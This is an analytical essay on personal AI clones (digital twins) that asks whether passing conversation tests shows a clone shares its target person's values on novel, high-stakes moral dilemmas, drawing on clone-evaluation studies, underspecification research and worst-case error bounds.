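# Personal AI clones and novel high-stakes moral dilemmas

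## Personal AI clones and the argument that they diverge where it matters

A personal AI clone is a language model prompted with, or trained on, one person's words, answers and choices so that it responds as that person would. The person it should match is its target person. Researchers often call such a system a "digital twin", a term borrowed from engineering, where it means a computer model of a physical product. An earlier name, "mimetic models", came from work on chess. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Mimetic models*, an essay by the computer scientist Reid McIlroy-Young, describes how he and his colleagues trained models to predict which move a particular player would make on a given board. They found no word for such models in the literature, so they used "mimetic models" to mean algorithms that learn from one individual's data to simulate that individual's decisions in new situations.

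Chess is a low-risk way to try out a personal AI clone, since a wrong prediction does little harm. But people now consult clones about business strategy and risk, and someone could in principle let a clone make a grave moral choice for the person it imitates. One argument for caution is that a clone that passes for the person in everyday conversation may still choose differently from them in unfamiliar, high-stakes moral dilemmas. This argument is easy to overstate because it tends to conflate a claim about evidence with a claim about how clones behave.

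### Clones, assistants and human-likeness

Plenty of software adapts to its user without being a clone. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes personalised agents, which are tools customised for someone, from personal agents, which replicate that person. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of personalised agents, models such an agent's behaviour as a policy π(a | s, h, p), the probability of taking action a given the state of the task s, the agent's internal state h (for instance, retrieved memories) and the user's preferences p. A good policy produces results that satisfy the user. A clone should instead take the action the person would have taken, even when that action is rude, mistaken or against the person's own interests. For example, a program that reminds a forgetful man of his sister's birthday assists him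 well but replicates him poorly, because he would probably have forgotten it.

In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) treats fidelity to a target person as logically independent of general human-likeness. A chatbot with an invented persona can pass for human without resembling anyone in particular, so whether people mistake a machine for a human is little evidence of whether it matches a specific person.

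### Three ways to build one

Developers make every clone from a base model, a general language model such as a version of Claude, Gemini or GPT. The simplest method is to put the person's record in the prompt, the text the model processes before it answers, with an instruction to respond as that person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, supplied each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters of text. Park, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, drew on surveys and two-hour interviews with 1,052 American adults. This method does not change the base model, so the clone exists only while the record is in the prompt.

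When a record is too long for that, developers use retrieval. Wellyanto and colleagues built a clone of their lead author from 434,085 messages, sent and received on six platforms between 2013 and 2024. Their system split the archive into chunks of 500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and indexed them by meaning. Each time a new message arrived in a chat, the system used the conversation so far as a search query and retrieved the 50 closest chunks, even if none of them had much to do with the question. It added these to a fixed part of the prompt, which contained instructions, personality scores, notes on the author's writing style and an autobiography. A typical prompt ran to about 31,000 tokens, of which about 25,000 were old messages. The autobiography took up about 3,300 and covered the author's ethical beliefs, education, religion and politics.

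Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what text it produces. The developer arranges the person's record as examples, each a piece of context followed by what the person said, and training adjusts the weights to make those replies more probable. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) applies this method to GPT-4.1-mini, using transcripts with added markers for the timing and rhythm of speech. The aim is to mimic conversational style, which a model could do well without anyone having checked its choices.

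Developers can freely combine these methods, which may copy different aspects of a person. Wellyanto and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which fine-tuning better captured a man's everyday chat style, while retrieval and memory methods did better on his opinions and preferences.

Whatever the method, the base model supplies what the record leaves out, including grammar, general knowledge, and answers to questions the record doesn't cover. The default answer is the one the base model gives when it has no information about the target person. Peng and colleagues obtained it with what they call an "empty persona", a prompt that is the same for everyone and contains nothing personal.

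A clone's guesses are rarely pure default answers, though. In Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next*, a journalist questioned a clone of himself made from an interview of nearly two hours. The clone correctly said that his family had dogs when he was growing up, although the only dogs he had mentioned were his relatives' current ones. He had also described a Colorado childhood full of camping trips. When he asked for an embarrassing memory, the clone invented a college party at which he fell onto a table of snacks. Both answers combined details from his interview with the base model's general knowledge of people's lives.

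### Who uses clones in 2026

People often use AI clones to hold conversations they are too busy to have themselves. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes how Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, made a clone from his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. His more than 1,000 employees can try ideas on it before bringing them to him. The podcaster Lenny Rachitsky's clone holds about 100 conversations a day. Lou Shipley, a senior lecturer at Harvard Business School, offered his clone for student meetings, but the students wanted to meet him instead. Meta is also building a clone of Mark Zuckerberg to talk with staff, according to unnamed sources in The Irish Times' *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (2026). Its training material includes his tone, mannerisms and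 recent thinking on company strategy.

Some firms also use clones of ordinary employees to answer colleagues' questions and cover part of a person's work during parental leave, according to Dagens PS's *Skapa en AI-klon*, a Swedish article that relays a BBC report. Stoller (2026), in *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin*, suggests that applicants might send a clone to a first interview.

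Simile, a start-up that sells clones of real consumers for companies to survey in market research, raised $200 million in July at a valuation of $2 billion, as Dina (2026) reported in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*. CVS Health used 400,000 of the clones to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile itself reports 85–99% accuracy, and Gallup, the polling organisation, is testing the method independently. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, write that Gallup will not use simulated answers for its published population estimates, and that it plans to measure how far accuracy falls as questions move away from the topics of the original interviews. Errors about individuals can partly cancel out in a survey of thousands, but not when a single clone stands in for one person.

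Chief financial officers and chief risk officers already use clones to help make decisions and examine risks, according to Mark Thomas, president of the consulting firm Escoute, in IT Brew's *So you want to make a digital twin of your IT leader*. His own clone has limited decision rights and must refer to a human any choice that exceeds a set threshold and falls outside its authority. It resembles what Brunet calls a delegate, a partial clone for a limited task. None of these articles describes a clone with the final say over a grave moral question, so the argument about such questions mostly concerns possible future uses of clones.

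### Novelty and high stakes

A threshold like Thomas's can sort decisions by how much is at stake, but it doesn't necessarily identify the novel ones. The argument depends on decisions being both high-stakes and novel.

A case is out-of-distribution for a model when it is unlike the cases developers used to build or test the model. For a clone, the relevant cases are mainly those in the target person's record, so whether and how far a dilemma is out-of-distribution depends on the person. A dilemma can closely resemble cases in the base model's training text, which may include a great deal of moral philosophy, and still be unlike anything the target person ever wrote or said.

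A novel high-stakes dilemma is a moral choice unlike anything in the person's data, with serious or irreversible consequences. An imaginary intensive care nurse has a clone that can draw on twenty years of her messages. She has discussed hundreds of times whether to withdraw a ventilator from a patient who will not recover, so that dilemma is high-stakes but not novel. She has never considered whether it is rude to cut in front of a delivery robot, but very little depends on the answer. Whether to consent to an implant that would probably restore her injured brother's speech and probably erase his memory of their family would be both novel and high-stakes. If her clone erred as often on questions like the robot one as on questions like the implant one, novelty alone might explain the errors, with no added effect from the high stakes.

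The nurse may also change her own answers over time. Park and colleagues asked participants the same questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, two weeks apart. Their retest agreement, the rate at which they gave the same answer both times, was 79.5%. A clone that missed about a fifth of those answers would therefore predict them roughly as well as the participants' own earlier answers did. A better measure of the clone's error is excess disagreement, which is its rate of disagreement with the person minus the person's rate of disagreement with themselves on retest. If a clone disagreed with the nurse on 30% of questions and she disagreed with herself on 20%, its excess disagreement would be 10 percentage points.

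### The argument in four premises

A conversation test is one in which judges try to tell the clone's replies from the person's. With that term in place, the argument runs:

1. Conversation tests sample mostly ordinary exchanges.
2. Agreement in ordinary exchanges leaves open how the clone answers in cases unlike them.
3. In those unlike cases, the clone relies partly on something other than the person's values.
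4. Those are the cases in which it matters most who decides.

These premises are open to different kinds of objection. Premise 1 describes how researchers currently run their tests, so a researcher could make it false by designing a more unusual test. Premise 2 is about what one can infer from agreement. Premise 3 is about what produces a clone's answers, so experiments on clones can test it directly. Premise 4 is a value judgement, and the case for or against it would be much the same if nobody had ever built a clone.

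In premise 4, "those cases" also has to mean cases that are high-stakes as well as novel. The delivery robot is unlike anything in the nurse's record, but it hardly matters who answers for her. Even on this narrower reading, a defender of the premise has to explain why it should matter less who decides about the ventilator, which is familiar to her and just as serious.

### Two claims that need different support

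The evidential claim is that passing a conversation test is weak evidence that a clone shares the person's values. The evidence is weak if a clone without those values would be nearly as likely to pass as a clone with them, in which case a pass should barely raise anyone's confidence. The more likely a pass is with shared values than without them, the more it should raise confidence. The claim depends only on premises 1 and 2. It does not imply that clones will get anything wrong, and it could be true even if every existing clone matched its target person perfectly, because the test would still be a poor way of finding that out.

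The divergence claim is the stronger claim that clones differ from their target persons most on novel high-stakes dilemmas, meaning that their excess disagreement, as measured above, is larger there than on other kinds of question. Premise 3 is necessary for this claim but not sufficient. Suppose the nurse's record contains nothing about implants, so her clone falls back on the default answer, which is to refuse consent. If she would refuse too, the clone has matched her choice for reasons unrelated to her. Even if clones do differ from people on grave dilemmas, they might differ more on other questions. People might largely agree about grave dilemmas and disagree widely about restaurants, in which case a clone that relied on default answers would do worst on restaurants. The only way to settle this is to give people and their clones the same dilemmas and the same ordinary questions, and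 compare how much their answers differ on each.

Premise 4 gives the reason to care about both claims, though it doesn't support the truth of either. If a clone misjudged only unusual, trivial cases, its errors would matter little.

The two claims also lead to different practical advice. Someone who accepts only the evidential claim has a reason to ask for a better test before trusting a clone with a choice like the implant, and the clone might pass it. The divergence claim gives a reason to expect failure and to keep such choices away from clones until somebody shows otherwise. Supporting it takes the kind of data that researchers still lacked when *Twin-2K-500* (2025) presented the dataset that Peng and colleagues later used. That paper calls for systematic study of where clones diverge from people, especially on medical and political questions.

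## What passing a conversation test shows

According to premise 1, conversation tests mostly sample ordinary exchanges. Researchers have run several such tests, and the results depend heavily on who the judges are and what they talk about. The judges seldom had reason to find out what the clone would do in a moral dilemma.

### Passing as human and passing as someone

In the Turing test, a judge chats by text and decides whether they are talking to a human or a machine. Language models now do well at it. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a study in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. Brunet notes that the model failed unless the researchers gave it an invented persona to play.

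A test of a clone needs a real target person, and it matters a great deal whether the judges know that person. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used some judges who knew the target and some who didn't. They made five clones of a volunteer from about ten years of private messaging history, roughly 72,000 messages, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One clone was fine-tuned on the messages, two looked up relevant old messages through a retrieval or memory system, and two combined fine-tuning with lookup. The volunteer and the clones answered 60 prompts. Half were daily conversation, such as what news they had seen recently, and half asked for personal opinions, such as whether they cared more about facts or opinions when reading the news. Judges then ranked the replies to each prompt by how plausibly they came from the volunteer. Seven judges had been friends with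 the volunteer for at least three years. The other five were strangers who had only a basic profile covering work, education and demographics.

The strangers ranked one of the clones as more convincing than the volunteer (p = 4.79 × 10⁻⁸). That clone used the memory system without fine-tuning, so it still wrote largely in the base model's style. The acquaintances ranked the clones without fine-tuning lowest, and most often put the volunteer's real replies first, ahead of the best clone (p ≈ 0.006). These p-values probably overstate the certainty, since they treat each ranking as independent when only twelve people produced them all. The experiment also had only one volunteer, so it is better evidence that strangers and acquaintances can disagree in this way than of how large the disagreement usually is.

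### Distinguishing advantage

Brunet proposes a measure of how well a judge can tell a clone from its target person. The judge repeatedly chooses which of two parties is the real person, and her accuracy is the share of choices she gets right. Her distinguishing advantage is |2 × accuracy − 1|. A judge who guesses is right half the time and has an advantage of 0, while one who is always right has an advantage of 1. The formula uses the absolute value because a judge who is right only 10% of the time can still tell the two apart well, but usually labels them the wrong way round. Her advantage is 0.8.

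The Personal Imitation Game, which Wellyanto and colleagues devised, fits this measure well. An interrogator chats by text for up to ten minutes with two players under aliases: the target, who behaves naturally, and an impersonator, who tries to pass for the target. All three know one another. In the main part of the clone study, 20 friends who had known the lead author for two to thirteen years each chatted with him and his clone. Nobody told them beforehand that a machine was involved. They identified him correctly in 13 of 20 rounds, for an accuracy of 0.65 and a distinguishing advantage of |2 × 0.65 − 1| = 0.30.

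Twenty rounds are too few to estimate the advantage precisely. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 43% to 82%, so the true advantage could be anywhere from 0 to 0.64. Judges who guessed at random would average about 0.18 over 20 rounds, not 0, because the advantage is an absolute value and below-chance accuracy also produces a positive score. Wellyanto and colleagues therefore claim neither that the clone does worse than the author nor that it matches him.

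In ten other rounds, the clone took the author's place and one of his friends tried to imitate him. Interrogators picked the clone over the friend in 7 of the 10, which is also compatible with chance. The head-to-head rounds between the author and the clone somewhat favoured the clone, because the author had to answer two chats at once while a separate copy of the clone handled each. The interrogators had also read the clone's messages in an earlier round, which may have helped or hurt it.

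Before testing the clone, Wellyanto and colleagues ran the game without AI, using ten groups of three friends. Interrogators picked the real target in 17 of 30 rounds and the impersonator, a different person with their own values, in the other 13. They were only about 1.3 times as likely to pick the target. Thirty rounds is a small number, and friends probably share many values. Even so, being picked was poor evidence of being the target, so it could hardly be good evidence of having the target's values.

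### The judge, the questions and the clock

According to Brunet, how well a clone passes depends on the judge and the test procedure as well as the clone. He suggests reporting either the average judge's result or the sharpest judge's, since they are useful for different purposes. A company whose clone handles customer enquiries may care about the average, but the sharpest judge's result should matter more to a woman who worries that a scammer will impersonate her to her husband.

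An older experiment shows how much the judge's knowledge can matter. For *Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3, now long outdated, on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett answered ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, free will and God, and the model produced four answers to each. The researchers discarded answers that were too short, and two for other reasons, but did not pick the best ones. Judges saw all five answers to a question and tried to identify Dennett's.

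| Judges | Number | Picked Dennett's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 48% |
| Online participants, mostly new to Dennett | 98 | 24% |
| Guessing | | 20% |

Schwitzgebel and colleagues predicted that the experts would be right at least 80% of the time. The formula for distinguishing advantage assumes two options, not five, but a standard correction for guessing gives a similar measure. If experts recognised the real answer in a share k of cases and guessed in the rest, then k + (1 − k)/5 = 0.51, which makes k about 0.39. The online participants did not do reliably better than chance. The experts did hardly better than the blog readers, most of whom had read more than 100 pages of Dennett. Some familiarity with his work helped a lot, but further expertise seems to have added little.

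In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 114 people chatted for three minutes at a time with clones of 12 people they knew, or with the people themselves. The best clone, a fine-tuned Llama model with a memory system, passed as the real person in 44% of its chats, while the real people passed in only 71% of theirs. A judge whose chats were split evenly between the person and this clone would be right about 63% of the time. Her distinguishing advantage would be 0.26, close to the 0.30 in the Personal Imitation Game.

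Each of these chats began from a prompt, which either raised a general topic, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich, or called for personal knowledge, such as the person's best vacation. On a scale from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human), the best clone averaged 3.19 on the general prompts and 4.17 on the personal ones. The same model without its memory system scored about 3.5 on both. A tester could therefore make the memory look helpful or harmful by changing the mix of prompts. Judges consistently caught the clones by asking about current events, such as the recent Super Bowl halftime show. Asking about local conditions at the person's location also worked. A clone with web search and access to the person's location might answer both kinds of question without matching the person's values any better.

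Brunet separates a test's calendar time from its number of exchanges and variety of situations, since ten exchanges over six months make a different test from ten thousand in a week. It seems plausible that a long test would be much stronger evidence than a short one, because a man's values would come up over half a year and a clone would have to capture them to keep fooling his wife. But Brunet knows of no study in which judges dealt with a clone over weeks or months, and the experiments here range from single written answers to ten-minute chats. Passing in everyday conversation may be even weaker evidence, since people usually aren't looking for an impostor. Wellyanto and colleagues expect a clone that fools a suspicious judge to pass more easily in ordinary use.

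All four experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so clones made from 2026 models may well pass more often. The findings about the judges should stay valid for longer.

### What the judges went by

Wellyanto and colleagues interviewed the players after each session and sorted the clues the players mentioned into twelve kinds. In the rounds with no AI, most groups relied on word choice, typing habits such as typos and emojis, conscientiousness and sociability. They rarely mentioned values and preferences. Of the seven interrogators who later chose the clone over the author, five cited writing style and four cited personality.

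Players also identified the clone by its style. Many found the imitation overdone, with too many emojis and the same greeting three times. One found it suspicious that the clone let an insult pass, because the author would have pushed back. That is closer to a judgement of character, but the clone may have ignored the insult because it had been prompted to stay on topic. A clone that uses too many emojis might still share its target's values, so failing such a test is also weak evidence about values.

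Shi and colleagues found that how often a judge texted the person and how much experience the judge had with AI significantly predicted who would spot the clone, but how close the judge was to the person did not. Even friends and siblings struggled if they seldom texted the person. A sibling may know someone's values better than anyone else does without knowing how that person punctuates a text.

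The two kinds of prompt that Guo and colleagues used help to separate style from content. Fine-tuning helped more with daily conversation, while retrieval and memory helped more with opinions. Clones that combined fine-tuning and retrieval did best overall, beating retrieval alone in 69% of comparisons and fine-tuning alone in 61%. Fine-tuning alone also beat retrieval alone in 61% of comparisons, which suggests that style mattered more than content when a clone had only one of the two.

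In response to one prompt, the volunteer said they were more drawn to big cities than to the slower pace of small ones. The fine-tuned clone replied that both had their appeal, and received an average rank of 3.33, where lower is better. A clone with memory but no fine-tuning leaned towards big cities, with some hedging, and received 3.67. The judges slightly preferred the reply with no opinion to the one that matched the volunteer's opinion but not their voice, though the gap is small and this is a single prompt.

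"Personal opinion" is also a broad label. Guo and colleagues' examples concern cities, films and news. A friend of three years could easily know the volunteer's taste in films, but that would tell her very little about whether the volunteer would report a brother to the police.

The Dennett experiment comes closest to a moral question. Schwitzgebel and colleagues found that experts did best on the questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, at 80% and 76%. Those answers contained a clue, since Dennett called the two men "Dave" and "Jerry" while the model nearly always used their surnames. But experts also scored 64% on whether animals suffer, without any such clue. One of the model's answers to that question doubted that chimpanzees can suffer and compared treating animals humanely to treating a stone well. Experts gave it 1.20 on a five-point scale of how much it resembled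 what Dennett might say. So informed judges can notice a moral view that the person doesn't hold, if a question brings it out. Dennett had published on this theme, which probably helped the experts by giving them something to compare the answer with.

All this contrasts with what people say makes someone who they are. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked people which changes to a person's mind would most alter that person's identity. According to Brunet's summary of their five experiments, participants considered moral traits more essential than memory, and basic perception no more essential than physical traits. *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics* describes a follow-up study of 248 caregivers who were relatives of patients with neurodegenerative diseases. Brunet reports that a patient's loss of moral faculties did more than memory loss to make caregivers feel that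 the patient was no longer the same person. Memory also matters. *The moral self and moral duties* cites an earlier thought experiment in which surgeons transplant a patient's brain into another body. Participants judged that the patient, Jim, was "still Jim" if his memories survived the operation, but not if the surgeons erased them.

The two sets of findings are compatible. A fingerprint identifies a person without being part of what makes them who they are, and a judge with ten minutes will look for whatever distinguishes two players fastest. The caregivers had far longer and could see how a patient treated other people. Brunet hypothesizes from their answers that people close to the target person would notice a change in a clone's values before any other change. He has proposed an experiment to test this but hasn't run it. So far, the traits that people consider most central to a person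 seem to be among those that judges in conversation tests use least.

### How often a grave dilemma comes up

Even a judge who cared only about values would learn nothing about how a clone answers grave dilemmas if none came up. Suppose, for illustration, that each exchange independently has a 0.5% chance of raising one. A conversation of 100 exchanges would then have about a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of containing none, and the judge would need about 600 exchanges to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Games in the clone study by Wellyanto and colleagues averaged 43 messages. Even if every message counted as a separate exchange, about 81% of games of that length would contain no grave dilemma at this rate.

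Real exchanges aren't independent, which makes a conversation test even less likely to include a dilemma. People who start on a grave subject tend to stay on it. If dilemmas came in runs of ten exchanges but still made up 0.5% of the total, a new run would begin only once in about 2,000 exchanges, and roughly 95% of conversations of 100 exchanges would contain no dilemmas.

The true rate is uncertain and surely varies between people. *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* (Atari, Mehl and colleagues, 2023) reports that moral talk of any kind is scarce in ordinary conversation, and grave dilemmas can only be a part of it. But *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* describes smaller dilemmas as commonplace predicaments that involve competing values and conflicting obligations to other people. A long chat might include several of these, such as whether to lend money to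 an unreliable cousin, and the judge might learn something about the clone's values from its replies. Premise 2 addresses how far that carries over to graver cases.

Testers can also set the rate by choosing the topic. Players in the Personal Imitation Game discussed a baby elephant stranded on a skyscraper, a runaway train and a time bomb in a busy museum. These are high-stakes planning exercises, but none requires a choice between values, so they aren't counterexamples to premise 1. The museum task was to make a plan that would harm neither the visitors nor the priceless artefacts. If the players had had time to save only one or the other, the same ten minutes would have included a dilemma.

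### Asking about dilemmas directly

A judge who knows the target person can raise a dilemma in the first message, and then the 61% figure no longer applies. This is a good reply to premise 1, which holds only for the tests researchers have run so far. Wellyanto and colleagues disqualified players who asked personal questions unrelated to the topic, so that nobody could win by asking about last year's birthday present. Guo and colleagues fixed every prompt in advance, but another researcher could drop both restrictions.

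The judge would then have to score the answers, which is harder than asking the questions. Suppose the intensive care nurse's husband asks her clone whether she would consent to her brother's implant, and the clone says she wouldn't. To score this, he needs to know what she would choose, but she has never considered it. He can only infer her answer from how she has talked about her patients and her brother, and the clone's answer is partly based on the same material. If he and the clone reach the same wrong answer, he will pass the clone.

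Something similar happened to the Dennett experts on the question of whether anyone could build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett answered that today's smart machines have no beliefs, because they can't act on them. Only 5 of the 25 experts picked that answer, while 11 picked one of the model's, that some existing robots already have beliefs and desires. Schwitzgebel and colleagues later learned that Dennett's answer had seemed to clash with his early work. The experts' expectation was reasonable, and Dennett later wished he had added that chess computers are agents of a very limited sort. But the experts and the model had both learned about him from his published writing, and it led them to the same answer when he gave a different one.

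The husband would need to know more than his wife's choice. He can learn little from a mismatch if her own answer changes from week to week, or from a match if the default answer would have been the same. He would also need several dilemmas, because even on one that splits people evenly, a clone that knew nothing about her would match her half the time by luck. It would match her on five out of five only about 3% of the time. A clone can also make her choice for reasons she would reject, in which case it may choose differently from her on the next dilemma.

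None of these experiments measured how well friends or relatives can predict each other's choices in grave dilemmas, so it is unclear how good a judge the husband would be. He could avoid the problem by having his wife answer the dilemmas first and keeping her answers from the clone, as in the sealed tests described later. Schwitzgebel and colleagues did part of this when they collected Dennett's answers before the model produced any. But once the nurse has written down her choices, anyone can compare them with the clone's, and whether the clone sounds like her no longer matters.

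## Why the same everyday answers fit different values

According to premise 2, even if a clone's answers in ordinary exchanges agree with those of the person it imitates, that doesn't establish how it will answer in different kinds of cases. Part of this claim follows from logic alone, so an invented example is enough to show it.

Ruth never betrays a confidence. Her messages show her keeping a few hundred small secrets, such as a colleague's pregnancy, a cousin's failed driving test and a neighbour's debts. The benefit of telling would have ranged from 1, perhaps for sparing a colleague an awkward lunch, to 20, perhaps for warning her brother before he lends the neighbour money. Ruth's clone instead gives secrecy a weight of 100 and tells whenever the benefit is greater than that. Since no benefit in Ruth's record is above 20, the clone keeps every secret she kept.

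Then a friend who inspects buses admits to Ruth, in confidence, that he approved a school bus without checking its brakes. The benefit of telling is 500. Ruth keeps his secret, while the clone reports him. Many people would prefer the clone's choice, and it may well be better, but it isn't Ruth's. Nobody who compared the two on her record could have predicted the difference.

The record rules out every weight below 20, since a clone with a weight of 15 would have warned the brother. But every weight above 20 fits equally well, including Ruth's own, which is infinite. An answer about a larger secret, such as one worth 200, would narrow the range further, because it could distinguish between weights that give the same answer on even a thousand more secrets of the original size.

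### Models that agree until the data run out

Machine learning researchers call this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this from cases in which the training data favour the wrong rule. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions that they consider cancerous, and one model for diagnosing lesions learned to rely on the ink. Relying on the ink improves accuracy on those photographs, so training favours it. Ruth's record isn't misleading in this way, because "never tell" fits it perfectly, but "tell above 100" fits it just as well.

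An older experiment shows how far underspecified language models can differ. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top. On an ordinary test, they all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two agreed on about 93% of the questions. But their scores ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second.

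The choice of base model can matter too. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compares copies of BERT that began their initial training from different random seeds. The copies usually gave the same answers on more than 90% of ordinary test examples, but their accuracy on a set of unusual sentences varied over a range of nearly 20%.

But unfamiliarity alone didn't make the models disagree. McCoy and colleagues used six main categories of unusual sentences, and the 100 copies were reasonably consistent on five of them. They disagreed on the sixth, where a shortcut (assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words) gives the wrong answer. Similarly, Ruth might hear a secret about a delivery robot, with a benefit of 10. Although she has never kept a secret like it, she and her clone would both keep this one.

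Good performance on familiar cases can also be a reasonable guide to performance on unfamiliar ones. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes an experiment with coloured images of handwritten digits, where colour was a partly misleading clue. When few of the training labels were wrong, models that did better on familiar images also did better on unfamiliar ones. When many were wrong, the relationship reversed, but only for models that had memorised the bad labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares algorithms that estimate how well an image model will do on new data. These algorithms failed when a strong but misleading correlation defined the subgroups, and worked fairly well on subgroups without one.

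If these findings carry over from images to people, a clone that matches its target person better in conversation will often match them better in other situations. But Ruth's record has the kind of correlation that causes trouble. In it, "someone told her in confidence" and "telling would do little good" always occur together, so a clone can't learn from her choices which of the two keeps her quiet.

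### How much a low error rate can hide

Ruth's clone matched her perfectly on ordinary secrets. Real clones make mistakes, so suppose a clone disagrees with its target person on a share e of ordinary exchanges, and some class of dilemmas makes up a share p of those exchanges. Let d be the clone's rate of disagreement within the class and r its rate on everything else. Then

e = p·d + (1 − p)·r

Since r cannot be negative, p·d can be at most e, so d can be at most e/p. No rate can exceed 1 either, which gives

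d ≤ min(1, e/p)

Suppose a clone disagrees with the person it copies on 2% of exchanges, and a class of dilemmas makes up 0.5% of exchanges. In 10,000 exchanges, that means 200 disagreements and 50 dilemmas. The clone could disagree on all 50 dilemmas and on 150 exchanges about other subjects. Since e/p is 4, the limit is 100%, so the low overall error rate doesn't rule out disagreement on every dilemma.

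| Share of exchanges in the class | Highest possible disagreement within it, if e = 2% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 2% or less | 100% |

If the class never comes up, p is 0 and p·d ≤ e holds for any d, so the ordinary exchanges don't constrain the clone's answers to such dilemmas. This is true for Ruth because no secret in her record is worth more than 20.

The formula limits what anyone can infer but doesn't predict the clone's error rate on the dilemmas. An overall disagreement rate of 2% is compatible with the clone getting 2% of the dilemmas wrong, if the disagreements are spread evenly, or none wrong, if they all concern restaurants. Anyone who predicts a high error rate on the dilemmas needs another reason to think the errors are concentrated there.

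The formula is a simple case of a quantity that statisticians use for rare losses, the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the worst share α of cases. According to *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, the average loss in any set of cases with probability α or more cannot exceed

min over t of { t + E[(X − t)₊] / α }

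where E means the average and (X − t)₊ means X − t or zero, whichever is larger. Let X be 1 when the clone disagrees and 0 when it agrees, and let α be p. Then t = 0 gives e/p, t = 1 gives 1, and no other value of t gives less than the smaller of these. The paper also proves that estimating this quantity can take 1/α times as many samples as estimating an ordinary average. For a class that makes up 0.5% of exchanges, that is 200 times as many.

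Suppose a tester wants 95% confidence that the clone disagrees on at most 10% of the dilemmas. If she relies on ordinary conversation and the formula, she must show that e is at most 0.05%, which takes about 6,000 independent exchanges without a disagreement. If she asks only about dilemmas from the class, 29 matches in a row are enough.

The 6,000 clean exchanges are also unrealistic, because people don't match themselves that well. In the survey experiment described earlier, participants changed about a fifth of their answers within two weeks. With e at 20%, the formula gives no limit for any class that makes up a fifth of exchanges or less. Using excess disagreement instead doesn't solve this, because it can be negative on questions where a clone predicts someone's first answer better than the person's own second answer does. Enough negative values on easy subjects could hide a large positive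 one on dilemmas.

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, point out that training a model to minimise its average error does not guarantee a low error in every subpopulation. They propose a method that controls the worst error over all subpopulations of a given size. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) estimates the smallest subpopulation size at which a model's performance is sure to be acceptable. The guarantee on that estimate weakens as the subpopulation's share approaches zero, and the paper conjectures that this difficulty is fundamental.

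### A bound for unfamiliar cases

The e/p formula covers dilemmas that turn up now and then in ordinary conversation. A more general result applies even when they never do. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a model that learns from one kind of case and then has to deal with another, such as a spam filter trained on some people's email and given to a new user. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow, their bound is

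error on new cases ≤ error on familiar cases + ½ × divergence + λ

The divergence depends on which rules the model could have learned. Two of those rules might disagree on 1% of the familiar cases and 30% of the new ones, a gap of 29 percentage points. The divergence is twice the largest such gap between any pair of rules. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any one of the rules achieves, adding its error on the familiar cases to its error on the new ones.

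Suppose Ruth's clone could have learned any rule of the form "tell if the benefit is greater than w". The familiar cases are secrets worth 1 to 20, and the new ones are secrets worth 500. The clone's error on familiar cases is 0. The rules "never tell" and "tell above 100" agree on every familiar case and disagree on every new one, so half the divergence is 1, the highest it can be. λ is 0 because "never tell" is right about both kinds of case. The bound is therefore 1, which means the clone's error on new cases is at most 100%, as any error rate must be. The clone in this example does get every new case wrong, but a large bound means only that low error isn't guaranteed. A clone that had learned "never tell" would have the same bound and make no mistakes.

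A developer can roughly estimate the divergence without any answers from Ruth by training a classifier to tell ordinary questions from dilemmas. The easier they are to tell apart, the larger the divergence. Estimating λ, however, usually takes at least some labelled cases from the new domain, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020). For a clone, those labels are the person's own answers to dilemmas. λ could easily be large. If Ruth followed one rule about gossip and did whatever her late father would have done when lives were at stake, perhaps no single rule available to the clone would fit both. Ben-David and colleagues say that when λ is large, there is no hope of finding a good rule for the new cases by training on the familiar ones alone.

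### Measures that separate at the extremes

Two measures can agree closely for most people and still put different people at the extremes. If a million people took two strength tests with normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.9, the winner of the first test would typically score about 4.9 standard deviations above average on it, but only about 4.4 on the second. About six people would score higher than that on the second test.

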